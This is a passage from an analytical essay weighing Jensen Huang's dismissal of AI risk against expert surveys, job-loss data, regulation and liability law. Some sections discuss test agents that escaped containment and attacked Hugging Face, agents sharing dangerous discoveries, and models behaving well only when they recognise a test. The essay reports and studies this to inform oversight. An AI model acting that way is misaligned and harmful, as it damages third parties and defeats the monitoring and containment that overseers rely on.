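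Huang's claim that the warnings have no scientific basis is therefore too strong. Direct evidence now supports one of their premises, that capable agents will sometimes break rules and evade safeguards to reach a goal. There is no comparable evidence that this behavior would lead to extinction.

### What surveys of experts can tell us

The best-known forecasts give very different numbers, partly because they answer different questions:

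| Who | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2026 | Will the world end in 2030? | 0 per cent |
| Superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests), 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.38 per cent (median) |
| AI experts in the same study, 2022 | The same | 3 per cent (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will AI cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years? | 5 per cent (median) |
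| Hinton, since 2024 | Will AI cause human extinction within 30 years? | 10 to 20 per cent |

The 2023 figure comes from a survey by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues, which 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences answered. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Hinton's figure is therefore within the normal range for his field, and Huang's description of it as irresponsible would also apply to the estimates of a large share of AI researchers.

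But the survey's estimates are rough. When Grace and her colleagues asked a different group of respondents about extinction or a similar disaster caused specifically by people failing to control AI, the median rose to 10 per cent, even though a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause. The respondents evidently didn't have a precise figure in mind, and the wording affected their answers. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond.

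Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. In a 2022 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the risk of human extinction and also made forecasts about the near future. The median superforecaster gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that score in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated progress, which is a reason to distrust their confidence about AI, but this doesn't justify raising their extinction estimates by any particular amount, since faster progress could also bring better safeguards.

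Surveys can therefore show that serious concern is common among people who know the technology, but they can't measure the risk itself. There is no record of similar events to base an estimate on, and averaging a thousand guesses doesn't make up for that.

### Why 0 per cent and 10 per cent can both be honest answers

Hinton's estimate covers 30 years and Huang's covers only the period to 2030, so a risk that grows over time can fit both. Suppose the total risk over 30 years is 10 per cent, and the risk in each five-year period is double that of the one before as AI improves. The risk in the first five years is then only about 0.17 per cent, or one in 600. A person who believed this could tell an interviewer that the world won't end in 2030. Huang hasn't given a number for the 2040s and 2050s.

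His zero still can't be literally right as a probability. Bayes' rule describes how a probability should change when new evidence arrives:

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) ÷ *P*(*E*)

*H* is the hypothesis, for example that AI causes a catastrophe by 2030, and *E* is the evidence. *P*(*H*) is the probability someone gave the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and *P*(*H* | *E*) is the probability they should give it afterwards. *P*(*E* | *H*) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and *P*(*E*) is how likely the evidence was overall.

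Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent before July should now put it at about 2.9 per cent if they think an attack like the one on Hugging Face is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The increase is modest because such attacks would also be expected under Huang's explanation, careless engineering in a young industry.

Someone who started at exactly zero would have to stay there, because *P*(*H*) is 0 and that makes the right-hand side of Bayes' rule 0 whatever the evidence. They would have to keep saying zero even while AI systems were taking over power stations. Someone who started at one in 10,000 would reach about 50 per cent after two independent pieces of evidence, each a hundred times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't.

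Huang's 0 per cent is best read as emphasis, since he reasons like someone who could change his mind. Tom's Hardware reported that he told Klein labs should shut if they had no way to contain their experiments, because "the damage is too great".

### What would settle the argument

A run of tests without an escape would support Huang only if it were very long. If a lab runs *n* independent tests and none fails, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that agents escape less than once in a million runs, it would need about three million runs without an escape. A large lab could manage that, since OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for one set of tests.

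Independence is the harder condition to meet. The 1,200 agents on the message board shared what they had learned, so when one discovered something dangerous, all of them soon posed the same danger. A clean record for one model is also weak evidence about the next, more capable one, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. A convincing record would have to include several generations of models and a substantial share of very hard or impossible tasks, the kind that set off the trouble in July.

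An escape from well-built containment would count against Huang's view, but labs would first have to agree on what counts as well built. Without a standard set beforehand, anyone can call a sandbox badly built once an agent gets out, and no escape could disprove his view. OpenAI now says that each protection should have several independent controls behind it, so that an agent has to defeat all of them at once. If outside engineers checked and approved such a system, and agents still got out without any human mistake, it would be hard to keep calling containment ordinary engineering. One such escape might only reveal a flaw in the standard, but several in a row, each after a repair, would come close to the situation in which Huang says the labs should close.

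Either result would depend on outsiders seeing what happened. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had neither the prototype nor a mandate to study its training. Until investigators get both, they can describe what agents did far better than they can explain why, and much of the disagreement between Huang and his critics is about why agents act as they do.

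## Huang and Amodei on jobs, and what employment data show

In May 2025 Dario Amodei forecast that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear because of AI in the next one to five years, and that American unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent. Two weeks later, at a press briefing during the VivaTech conference in Paris, Huang said he "pretty much" disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*. He expected everyone's job to change and some to become obsolete, but also expected many new jobs. "Whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people," he said.

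Huang overstated Amodei's forecast when he claimed that Amodei thought "everyone will lose their jobs". Even Amodei's worst case would leave four out of five American workers in a job. Huang also claimed that Amodei therefore thought only Anthropic should build AI. Anthropic denied this and said that Amodei stood by his concerns about entry-level work.

This dispute is easier to test than the one about extinction, because governments and payroll companies count jobs every month.

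### Amodei's forecast and how he has revised it

Amodei gave the forecast in an interview with Axios. Anthropic's research showed that companies were then using AI mostly to help people do their jobs, but he expected them to move towards having AI do the whole job, perhaps within a couple of years. According to Axios, he and others feared that employers would stop creating new posts, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace existing staff with AI agents. Young people looking for a first job would suffer before anyone else.

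In one scenario Amodei described, cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, but 20 per cent of people have no work. He suggested taxing AI companies perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue they earn each time somebody uses a model, and admitted that this would be against his own financial interest.

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that AI is a "general labor substitute for humans", as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*. He was answering the objection that people have feared mass unemployment from machines for two centuries, yet most of those who lost their jobs eventually found others. A weaver who lost work to a power loom could move to a job that looms couldn't do. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* summarizes his argument that the new jobs that would normally appear are the kind of mental work that AI can also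 do. AI has also been getting more capable, going from mediocre to very good at programming. People might therefore lose out because of their general level of ability, and retraining for another office job wouldn't help them much.

His wording has changed several times. In the January essay, he predicted that AI would "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, according to Axios. This is a weaker claim, because a job can be disrupted without disappearing. Counting five years from the essay's date also moves the deadline from May 2030 to January 2031.

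In May 2026 Amodei sounded much closer to Huang. At an event with Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. If AI did 90 per cent of a job, Amodei said, people would spend all their time on the remaining 10 per cent and get about ten times as much done. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, notes that Amodei immediately cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that an economy under that much strain might not adjust smoothly.

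A month later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite any efforts to prevent it. He thinks the pace of AI could overwhelm the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage, another reason people usually find new work. Comparative advantage means that even if AI were better at everything, it would make sense to use scarce AI where its lead was largest and leave the rest to people. This protects employment better than it protects wages. If AI were plentiful and could do an hour of somebody's work for $1, employers would have little reason to pay that person more than $1 an hour.

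Fortune (2026) said Amodei had walked back his prediction. That is partly true, since his June essay gives no percentage or date for the job losses. But he had only ever said that AI *could* cause losses on that scale, and he still thinks it could.

### Task and purpose

Huang mainly argues that people confuse a job's tasks, which AI may automate, with the larger purpose the job serves. According to Fortune (2026), he made this point on Lex Fridman's podcast to reassure people worried about their work. For example, a software engineer's task is to write code, and the purpose is to solve problems and find new needs, as Ma reported.

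He accepts that this doesn't protect everyone. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan in December 2025 that some jobs would go, according to Fortune (2025). "If your job is just to chop vegetables, Cuisinart's gonna replace you," he said, referring to the food processor brand. IBTimes UK's *'You WILL Lose Your Job to AI If...'* reported the same warning from the Fridman interview, that people whose jobs consist entirely of repetitive tasks are vulnerable. Much customer service work fits this description, because an agent who resets passwords and traces parcels from a script has little left to do once software handles the script.

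The distinction usefully describes the work that remains for people, but it doesn't show how many people an employer will need to do it. After AI takes over document review, a law firm will still advise its clients, but it may do so with half as many lawyers.

If Huang is right about which part of a job AI takes over, entry-level workers should be the first to suffer, as Amodei predicted. Companies usually give routine tasks to new staff, who learn the purpose of the job by doing them, while senior people decide what needs doing.

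Huang also argues that there will always be more to do. He told CNN in July 2025 that productivity gains lead to job losses only "if the world runs out of ideas", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*. He pointed out that productivity and employment had both risen over the past 300 years, and again in the computer age. In 2026 he applied this argument to programming, saying that the world needs a trillion lines of code a day, while pessimists assume it needs a fixed amount, perhaps a billion.

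His history is right for the economy as a whole. But new ideas create jobs only if customers can pay for the results and producing them takes people. If demand for code did rise a thousandfold, but AI also let each engineer produce a thousand times as much, the world would need the same number of engineers as before.

In the same interview, published in May 2026, Huang estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs in the last few years. Ma reports Huang's reasoning, that companies which adopt AI grow faster and hire more, but cites no study or count to support the number. The estimate could be right, since data-centre construction alone employs many people. But it leaves out any jobs that AI has removed, so it can't show that AI increased employment overall. Half a million is also only about 0.3 per cent of the American workforce.

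Huang has become more dismissive since VivaTech. He called the forecast about entry-level jobs "ridiculous" in the May interview, and by July he was calling fears of mass job losses "complete nonsense", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’*.

### When higher productivity adds jobs and when it removes them

Both men's arguments depend on how customers respond when something gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent.

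Suppose AI doubles the output of each worker at a firm with 100 workers, and the firm halves its price. If the elasticity of demand is a constant *e*, sales rise to 2^*e* times their old level, so the firm needs 100 × 2^*e* ÷ 2 workers.

However, the price may not fall by half. If wages are 60 per cent of the firm's costs, doubling output per worker halves the wages needed for the same output, which cuts total costs by only 30 per cent. The last column of the table shows what happens if the firm passes on that whole saving and pays nothing for the AI.

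| Elasticity of demand | Sales after the price halves | Workers needed | Workers needed if the price falls by only 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 71 | 60 |
| 1.0 | Twice as much | 100 | 71 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 141 | 85 |

Huang's claim that productive companies hire more people is therefore true when demand is elastic enough. The elasticity has to be above 1 in the first case and above about 1.9 in the second, a level that most products probably don't reach.

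History has examples of both outcomes. When American farming became more productive, people didn't eat many times as much, so agriculture's share of the country's workers fell from more than a third in 1900 to less than 2 per cent today. The economist James Bessen has shown that machines took over about 98 per cent of the labour in weaving a yard of cotton during the nineteenth century, yet the number of American weavers grew because people who had owned very few clothes bought many more. Once most people had plenty of clothes, demand stopped keeping up with productivity and the jobs began to disappear. An industry can therefore add jobs for decades, as Huang expects, before losing them, as Amodei fears.

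Huang may also be generalising from unrepresentative companies, because he sells chips to firms that adopt AI and would mostly see those firms hiring. A firm that adopts AI early can undercut its rivals and take their customers, so its sales respond much more to a price cut than the whole industry's do. It might grow from 100 workers to 141 while its competitors lay off more than 41.

Amodei's example of automating 90 per cent of a job makes the possible job losses and gains larger. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the part of a process that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, each can produce at most ten times as much. With prices a tenth of what they were, the firm of 100 would need about 32 workers at an elasticity of 0.5 and 316 at an elasticity of 1.5. But if AI learns to do the last tenth as well, the firm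 will need no workers, however much its customers buy.

The men disagree about that last tenth at least as much as about demand. Huang thinks every real job has a purpose that people will keep. Amodei thinks AI may eventually take over that part too. The present evidence favours Huang. Lichtenberg reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no occupation in the American government's database in which Claude handled all the tasks. But this finding describes the Claude models people were using by July 2026, and Amodei's forecast is about better ones.

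### What happened to radiologists

Huang's favourite example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

The ten years have now passed, and hospitals still compete to hire radiologists. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American radiology training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year, 4 per cent more than in 2024. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36 per cent over that decade, so radiologists' pay rose by about 9 per cent after inflation. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 per cent more radiologists than when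 Hinton made his forecast.

By then, American regulators had approved hundreds of AI products for radiology, and the Mayo Clinic used many of them. Huang's explanation, as he told Rogan, is that studying the image is "simply a task in service of diagnosing the disease". Mousa cites a study of three hospitals which found that radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time reading images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to do and supervise them. By Amdahl's law, if AI did all the reading instantly, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many cases. An ageing population that needs more scans could absorb that increase.

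Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair account of the technology, but his 2016 advice was still bad. American radiologists train for about nine years after university, so if students had followed the advice, hospitals would now lack the specialists who began training in 2016. This case is the best support for Huang's warning that gloomy forecasts can cause shortages of essential workers.

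Radiology doesn't show how AI will affect jobs across the economy, though, because people chose it as an example after the forecast had failed. Radiologists are also unusually well protected. The law requires a licensed doctor to take responsibility for the diagnosis, insurers pay for a doctor's reading, and patients seldom see the price. Translators and call-centre workers have almost none of this protection. Their occupations could suggest a much gloomier outlook, but would prove just as little about the economy as a whole.

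Huang has given career advice similar to Hinton's. Thubron notes in *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning* that Huang said more than once in 2024 that AI would make programming less important to learn, and that children should focus on subjects such as biology, manufacturing or farming. In 2026 he said it would be "hurtful" to convince graduates not to become software engineers if the country turned out to need more of them. He could reply that he meant only the task of coding, but Hinton makes almost the same defence about reading scans.

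### What payroll records show about young workers

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from Stanford. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They matched each job title to an occupation and divided the occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. They then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

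They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent overall and about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young people who held exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89, about 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would be if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

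About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, which may have had nothing to do with AI. The gap therefore doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19 per cent of these jobs.

Several details fit Amodei's account of how the losses would begin. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, as Axios had said they would at first. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where, according to data on Claude use, people mainly have AI do the work for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge from books and courses more easily than knowledge from experience, which would explain why the losses fell on new graduates and not on their managers.

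The study found that the change has been in the number of jobs rather than in basic salaries, so the wage collapse some economists fear hasn't begun in this sample.

The gap has also grown, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Earlier editions of the study reported lower headline figures of 13 and then 16 per cent, but they used a different method, which adjusted for whatever else was happening at each firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the simpler comparison because it needs no modelling choices. That makes it easier to check, but more influences other than AI can affect it. They say they are describing a pattern and haven't shown what caused it.

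### Whether something other than AI explains the gap

Remote work is one possible cause. People can also work from home in many of the occupations most exposed to AI. A company may be reluctant to hire a beginner it cannot train in person, and it can hire somebody abroad for a job that can be done from anywhere. Both practices spread after the pandemic, at about the same time as AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how much remote work each occupation involves, partly using data from the economists Lambert and Schindler, and the gap remained. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why employment would fall where people use AI to automate tasks but not where they use it as an assistant. Still, the two explanations are hard to separate completely because so many jobs are both exposed to AI and remote.

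The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, well before 2026, and it persists when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Both findings weaken another possible explanation, that higher rates caused the gap by hurting technology companies, which hire many young graduates.

Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations that need similar levels of schooling, so part of it may reflect a weaker job market for graduates in general. But AI is best at the sort of work that graduates do, so it might have weakened that market. The figures can't show whether it did.

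Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although the difference was back to about its old level by November 2022. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than typical American firms and employ more people in exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The gap is probably real, but 19 per cent may be too high for the country as a whole.

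Research on individual firms gives mixed results. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard studied about 285,000 American firms in 2025 and found that firms that adopted generative AI cut back on junior staff compared with those that didn't, again mainly by hiring fewer. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to government records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI agents were much less capable, and Danish employers may differ from American ones. Firms that choose to adopt AI also differ from other firms in ways that could affect hiring regardless of AI, so neither study is conclusive.

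National unemployment figures support Huang so far. The American rate was 4.2 per cent in June 2026, which the Federal Reserve considers full employment. Lichtenberg reported that McCrory found unemployment hadn't risen faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. But McCrory accepted that companies were hiring fewer young people in those jobs.

These findings are compatible with Stanford's. The government classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one doesn't count as an unemployed programmer or accountant. Others may take work in a shop or stay at university, and neither group adds to the unemployment rate. A hiring freeze can therefore seriously harm young people before it appears in the statistics McCrory used.

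Goldman Sachs once put net American job losses from AI at roughly 16,000 a month and has since lowered that figure, according to Fortune. Even at 16,000 a month, losing the 10 million jobs that separate today's unemployment rate from 10 per cent would take about 50 years. But the bank's economist Joseph Briggs also estimated that AI could displace 15 million people, 9 per cent of the workforce, over the next decade, or 125,000 a month. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because the first is a net figure and most of those displaced could find other work, but a great many people would have to change jobs.

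### What would prove either man right, and by when

Amodei's original five-year period ends in May 2030. For his forecast to come true by then, entry-level white-collar employment would have to fall to about half of what it would otherwise have been, and unemployment would have to reach at least 10 per cent.

The Stanford gap isn't growing fast enough to reach half by May 2030. It widened by 4 percentage points in 11 months, and at that rate it would be about 36 per cent by then. That would be a disaster for young graduates and would make Amodei look far more perceptive than Huang, but his forecast will come true only if job losses speed up. Amodei expects them to, because he thinks AI is improving faster.

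An unemployment rate of 10 per cent wouldn't be enough to prove Amodei right. America reached that level in 2009 because of a financial crisis. The rise would have to be clearly larger in occupations exposed to AI and last beyond the end of an ordinary recession. A collapse in AI investment might also put many people out of work, without showing that AI had become too capable.

Anthropic (2026) has published a scale for judging the damage. It treats unemployment of about 5 per cent as a normal economy in which many people are changing jobs, about 10 per cent as equivalent to a recession, and anything above historical peaks as a transformation that would need permanent income support. America was still at the lowest level in June 2026. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and the number of people who have stopped looking for work, because any of these could worsen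 while unemployment stayed low.

McCrory, who works at Amodei's company, wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. Huang's confidence will look badly misplaced if AI has noticeably raised unemployment by July 2027, but Amodei's prediction will still have almost three years to come true if it hasn't.

Huang has set no deadline, so his view is harder to test. A reasonable deadline would be the same date in 2030. If by then most companies use AI heavily, unemployment is still around 5 per cent, and young people are getting jobs in exposed occupations as easily as in others, he will have been right about nearly everything that matters here. Low unemployment wouldn't be enough without the recovery in hiring, because he promised at VivaTech that new jobs would replace the obsolete ones. Low unemployment would also prove little if companies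 had hardly adopted AI.

If the jobs do disappear, Huang could still say that the world ran out of ideas, and nobody can measure the supply of ideas. Employment is easier to track, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* does so by age and exposure to AI, using the same payroll company's records. A recovery among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs would be the best early sign that Huang is right.

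## Whether existing law and market pressure are enough

Huang doesn't think governments need new laws to make AI safe. He wants companies to hold back products they don't trust, and he thinks customers and the courts will punish companies that release them anyway. Amodei and many lab employees doubt this will work, because a lab that holds back a product may lose out to a competitor that doesn't.

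### What Huang said in September 2026

Huang was bluntest at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. "The market forces are already there, we don't need any new laws," he said (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*). He said a company shouldn't release a product unless it is confident the product is safe. According to Business Today, he also said a company whose AI seems to be getting out of control should pause, fix the problem and then continue.

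He qualified this within days. On 17 September, at an AI meeting hosted by King Charles in Scotland, he told journalists that AI is a technology and that lawmakers should regulate the products people build with it. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him as saying that health care and transport already have their own rules, and that lawmakers should add to those rules when an AI product goes wrong in a way they don't cover. The following week he told Klein he would "absolutely add more regulation" for self-driving cars if something was missing, CNA reported in *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*. So he accepts new rules for particular products but objects to rules on how labs develop AI.

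In the same interview he said that if labs had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He added that companies could face civil and perhaps criminal liability. "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," he said, according to Tom's Hardware. He didn't say who would shut the labs down. No American agency has clear power to close a lab for insecure testing, so unless the lab closed itself, someone would probably have to persuade a court to order it.

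Huang had sounded more open to a national law nine months earlier, in December 2025, when he told reporters in Washington that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and that a single federal rule would be wiser. This is the usual argument for preempting state laws, and it has some merit, since several states have taken up rules for frontier labs, including Illinois with SB 315. But Congress could also block state laws without replacing them, as a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI rules would have done. That freeze, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop in July 2025, would have come close to the arrangement Huang praised at Dreamforce.

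### The accord he signed

On 29 September Huang signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Trump, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump now wants officials to use for AI.) The accord has four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
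2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that managers fix the problems.

Huang had already supported outside auditors in the Klein interview. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the accord also includes the sentence "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". About two weeks after saying that no new AI law was needed, Huang therefore signed a document that allows for one, although he could fairly argue that "may" does not commit him to anything.

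Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common auditor or standard method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to test. Listed companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress set up a body in 2002 to inspect those auditors and punish bad work, but the accord has no equivalent.

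It also fits Nvidia's own models poorly. Once other people have downloaded an open-weight model, Nvidia can't monitor what it does.

### Whether the warnings are a bid for regulatory capture

Huang has long suspected that some labs warn about AI's dangers because they want rules that favour them. At VivaTech in June 2025 he claimed Amodei thought AI was so scary that "only they should do it", meaning Anthropic. He said companies that want to develop AI safely should do so openly, not "in a dark room".

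Anthropic replied that Amodei had never said this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO slams Anthropic's chief over his claims*, the company pointed out that he had called for a national transparency standard requiring all AI developers, including Anthropic, to tell the public about their models' abilities and risks. That July, on the *Big Technology* podcast, Amodei called Huang's claim "the most outrageous lie that I've ever heard". He was right to object on this narrow point, since Huang cited no statement in which Amodei had said anything like it.

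A year later Huang made the charge more carefully, suggesting that some companies were hoping for rules that would work "to their advantage", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*. He also urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives.

There is evidence that AI regulation can favour established companies. Compliance costs weigh most on small companies. A $5 million annual audit would cost a lab with $50 billion in revenue 0.01 per cent of that revenue, and a lab with $50 million 10 per cent. In 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that he favoured a government agency to license powerful AI models, and licences tend to protect companies that already have them. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has said that AI companies asked for protection from liability, though CNA noted that he didn't say which companies.

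Amodei's request for a waiver from competition law has also alarmed Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company. Gomez called the plan for labs to set safety standards together "a cartel by any other name", Ingham reported. He has an interest in the matter because he competes with these labs, but he is also someone such rules might hurt.

The evidence against the charge is at least as good. New York's new law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the small company in the audit example wouldn't have to comply. Amodei also opposes weakening labs' liability. The labs lobby in opposite directions, so they can't all be pursuing the same plan to capture the regulator. Brockman has helped fund a political group that fights state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to one that supports safeguards.

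The charge is therefore more convincing against some requests than others. A licensing system or a liability shield would help the established labs considerably, while a duty to publish information, with an exemption for small companies, would mostly burden the labs that ask for it.

Open-weight models are a harder case because nobody can withdraw them. A law requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be sensible on safety grounds, but it might also rid the closed labs of their cheapest competitors. Huang told Congress in December 2026 that the freedom to build with AI should not belong to "a handful of companies", Tom's Hardware reported. His worry is reasonable, although Nvidia would lose chip sales if open models disappeared.

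### Two labs deciding whether to race

Huang doesn't accept that competition forces labs to be careless. He told Klein that labs are "companies with agency" and that nobody forces them to release something they haven't tested. Dina reported that he also said it was new to him for chief executives to seek exemptions from antitrust and liability law to slow down.

A simple example shows what the lab employees mean by competitive pressure. Two labs each decide whether to pace or race, and the table gives each lab's benefit, with Lab A's first.

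| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B paces, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Lab A does better by 1 if it races, whatever Lab B does, and Lab B is in the same position. So both labs race and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had paced.

Suppose a lab that races can expect to lose an extra amount *L* through damages, fines and lost business. Racing then brings 4 − *L* against a rival that paces and 2 − *L* against one that races. If *L* is more than 1, pacing is better in both cases, and the labs slow down without any agreement or new law. Huang's view is coherent on these terms. For example, losses of 0.5 from lawsuits and 0.6 from lost business would be enough together.

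But *L* depends on both how much a lab would pay and how likely it is to have to pay. Suppose each unit is worth $10 billion, racing raises the chance of a serious accident by 20 percentage points, and the lab has to pay after half of such accidents. The expected cost is then a tenth of the average payment, so the average payment would have to exceed $100 billion to deter racing. If the lab always had to pay, the threshold would be $50 billion.

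The prospect of a huge liability doesn't always make a company careful enough to prevent a disaster. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 cost BP about $65 billion. Companies may underestimate the chance of a disaster they have never had.

A lab also can't lose more than it is worth. Amodei fears an attack that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which might exceed that limit. If the lab went bankrupt, its shareholders would lose their investment but wouldn't have to pay the remaining damages. The threat of lawsuits does even less to deter a lab from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

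Chief executives with a conscience might pace even if *L* were small, and Huang is in effect asking them to. But a lab that paces alone gets 1 while its rival gets 4, and the rival's AI may cause the accident anyway.

Labs also make this choice repeatedly, which helps Huang's case. Suppose each lab paces until the other races, and then races for good. A lab that keeps pacing gets 3 every round, while one that breaks away gets 4 once and 2 from then on. If a lab values each round at *d* times the one before, pacing pays when

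3 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* ≥ ½. Two patient labs could therefore hold back without a law, provided each could see what the other was doing. This is difficult when most of the work happens inside the labs, and it gets harder as more labs join. It could also fail if AI starts to improve itself quickly, because a short lead might then decide every later round.

### What the law covers when a test goes wrong

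At the Scottish meeting, Huang blamed AI's security problems on products that weren't ready for release, and said companies should test them in sealed laboratories. He compared an unready model to an omelette, a car and an aircraft engine. His advice, "Don't ship the product", would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came from a test and the victim was another company.

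The aircraft comparison supports the case made by Huang's opponents. In the United States, a manufacturer needs a federal certificate before it can fly an experimental aircraft, and early test flights must stay over open water or thinly populated areas. Rules like these apply before anyone sells the aircraft, partly to protect bystanders. American law has no similar permit for testing AI agents that can hack.

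Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. It mainly applies to things a company sells or distributes. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A European Union directive says it does and covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which excludes a prototype that never leaves the lab.

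A victim of a test could instead sue for negligence, but it would have to prove that the lab failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused its losses. OpenAI's dismissal of alarms in the weeks before July would help its case. The damages might still be small, because courts usually measure them by the harm done and often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. If Hugging Face won $50 million, that would be 0.005 units in the two-lab example. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should allow punitive damages for near misses that could have been far worse. That would make liability a much stronger deterrent, but courts would have to change how they award damages.

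Huang may end up with a say in whether Hugging Face takes legal action against OpenAI. Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware, so it controls any claim Hugging Face has against OpenAI. To pursue one, Nvidia would have to sue a major customer in which it holds shares.

Criminal liability is even less certain. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally get into computers without permission, so carelessness alone probably isn't enough. OpenAI told its agents to hack, but only inside a test, and it didn't intend them to enter Hugging Face's servers. A prosecutor could still argue that a lab that keeps running such tests after several escapes knows what will happen.

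### Antitrust law and joint pacing

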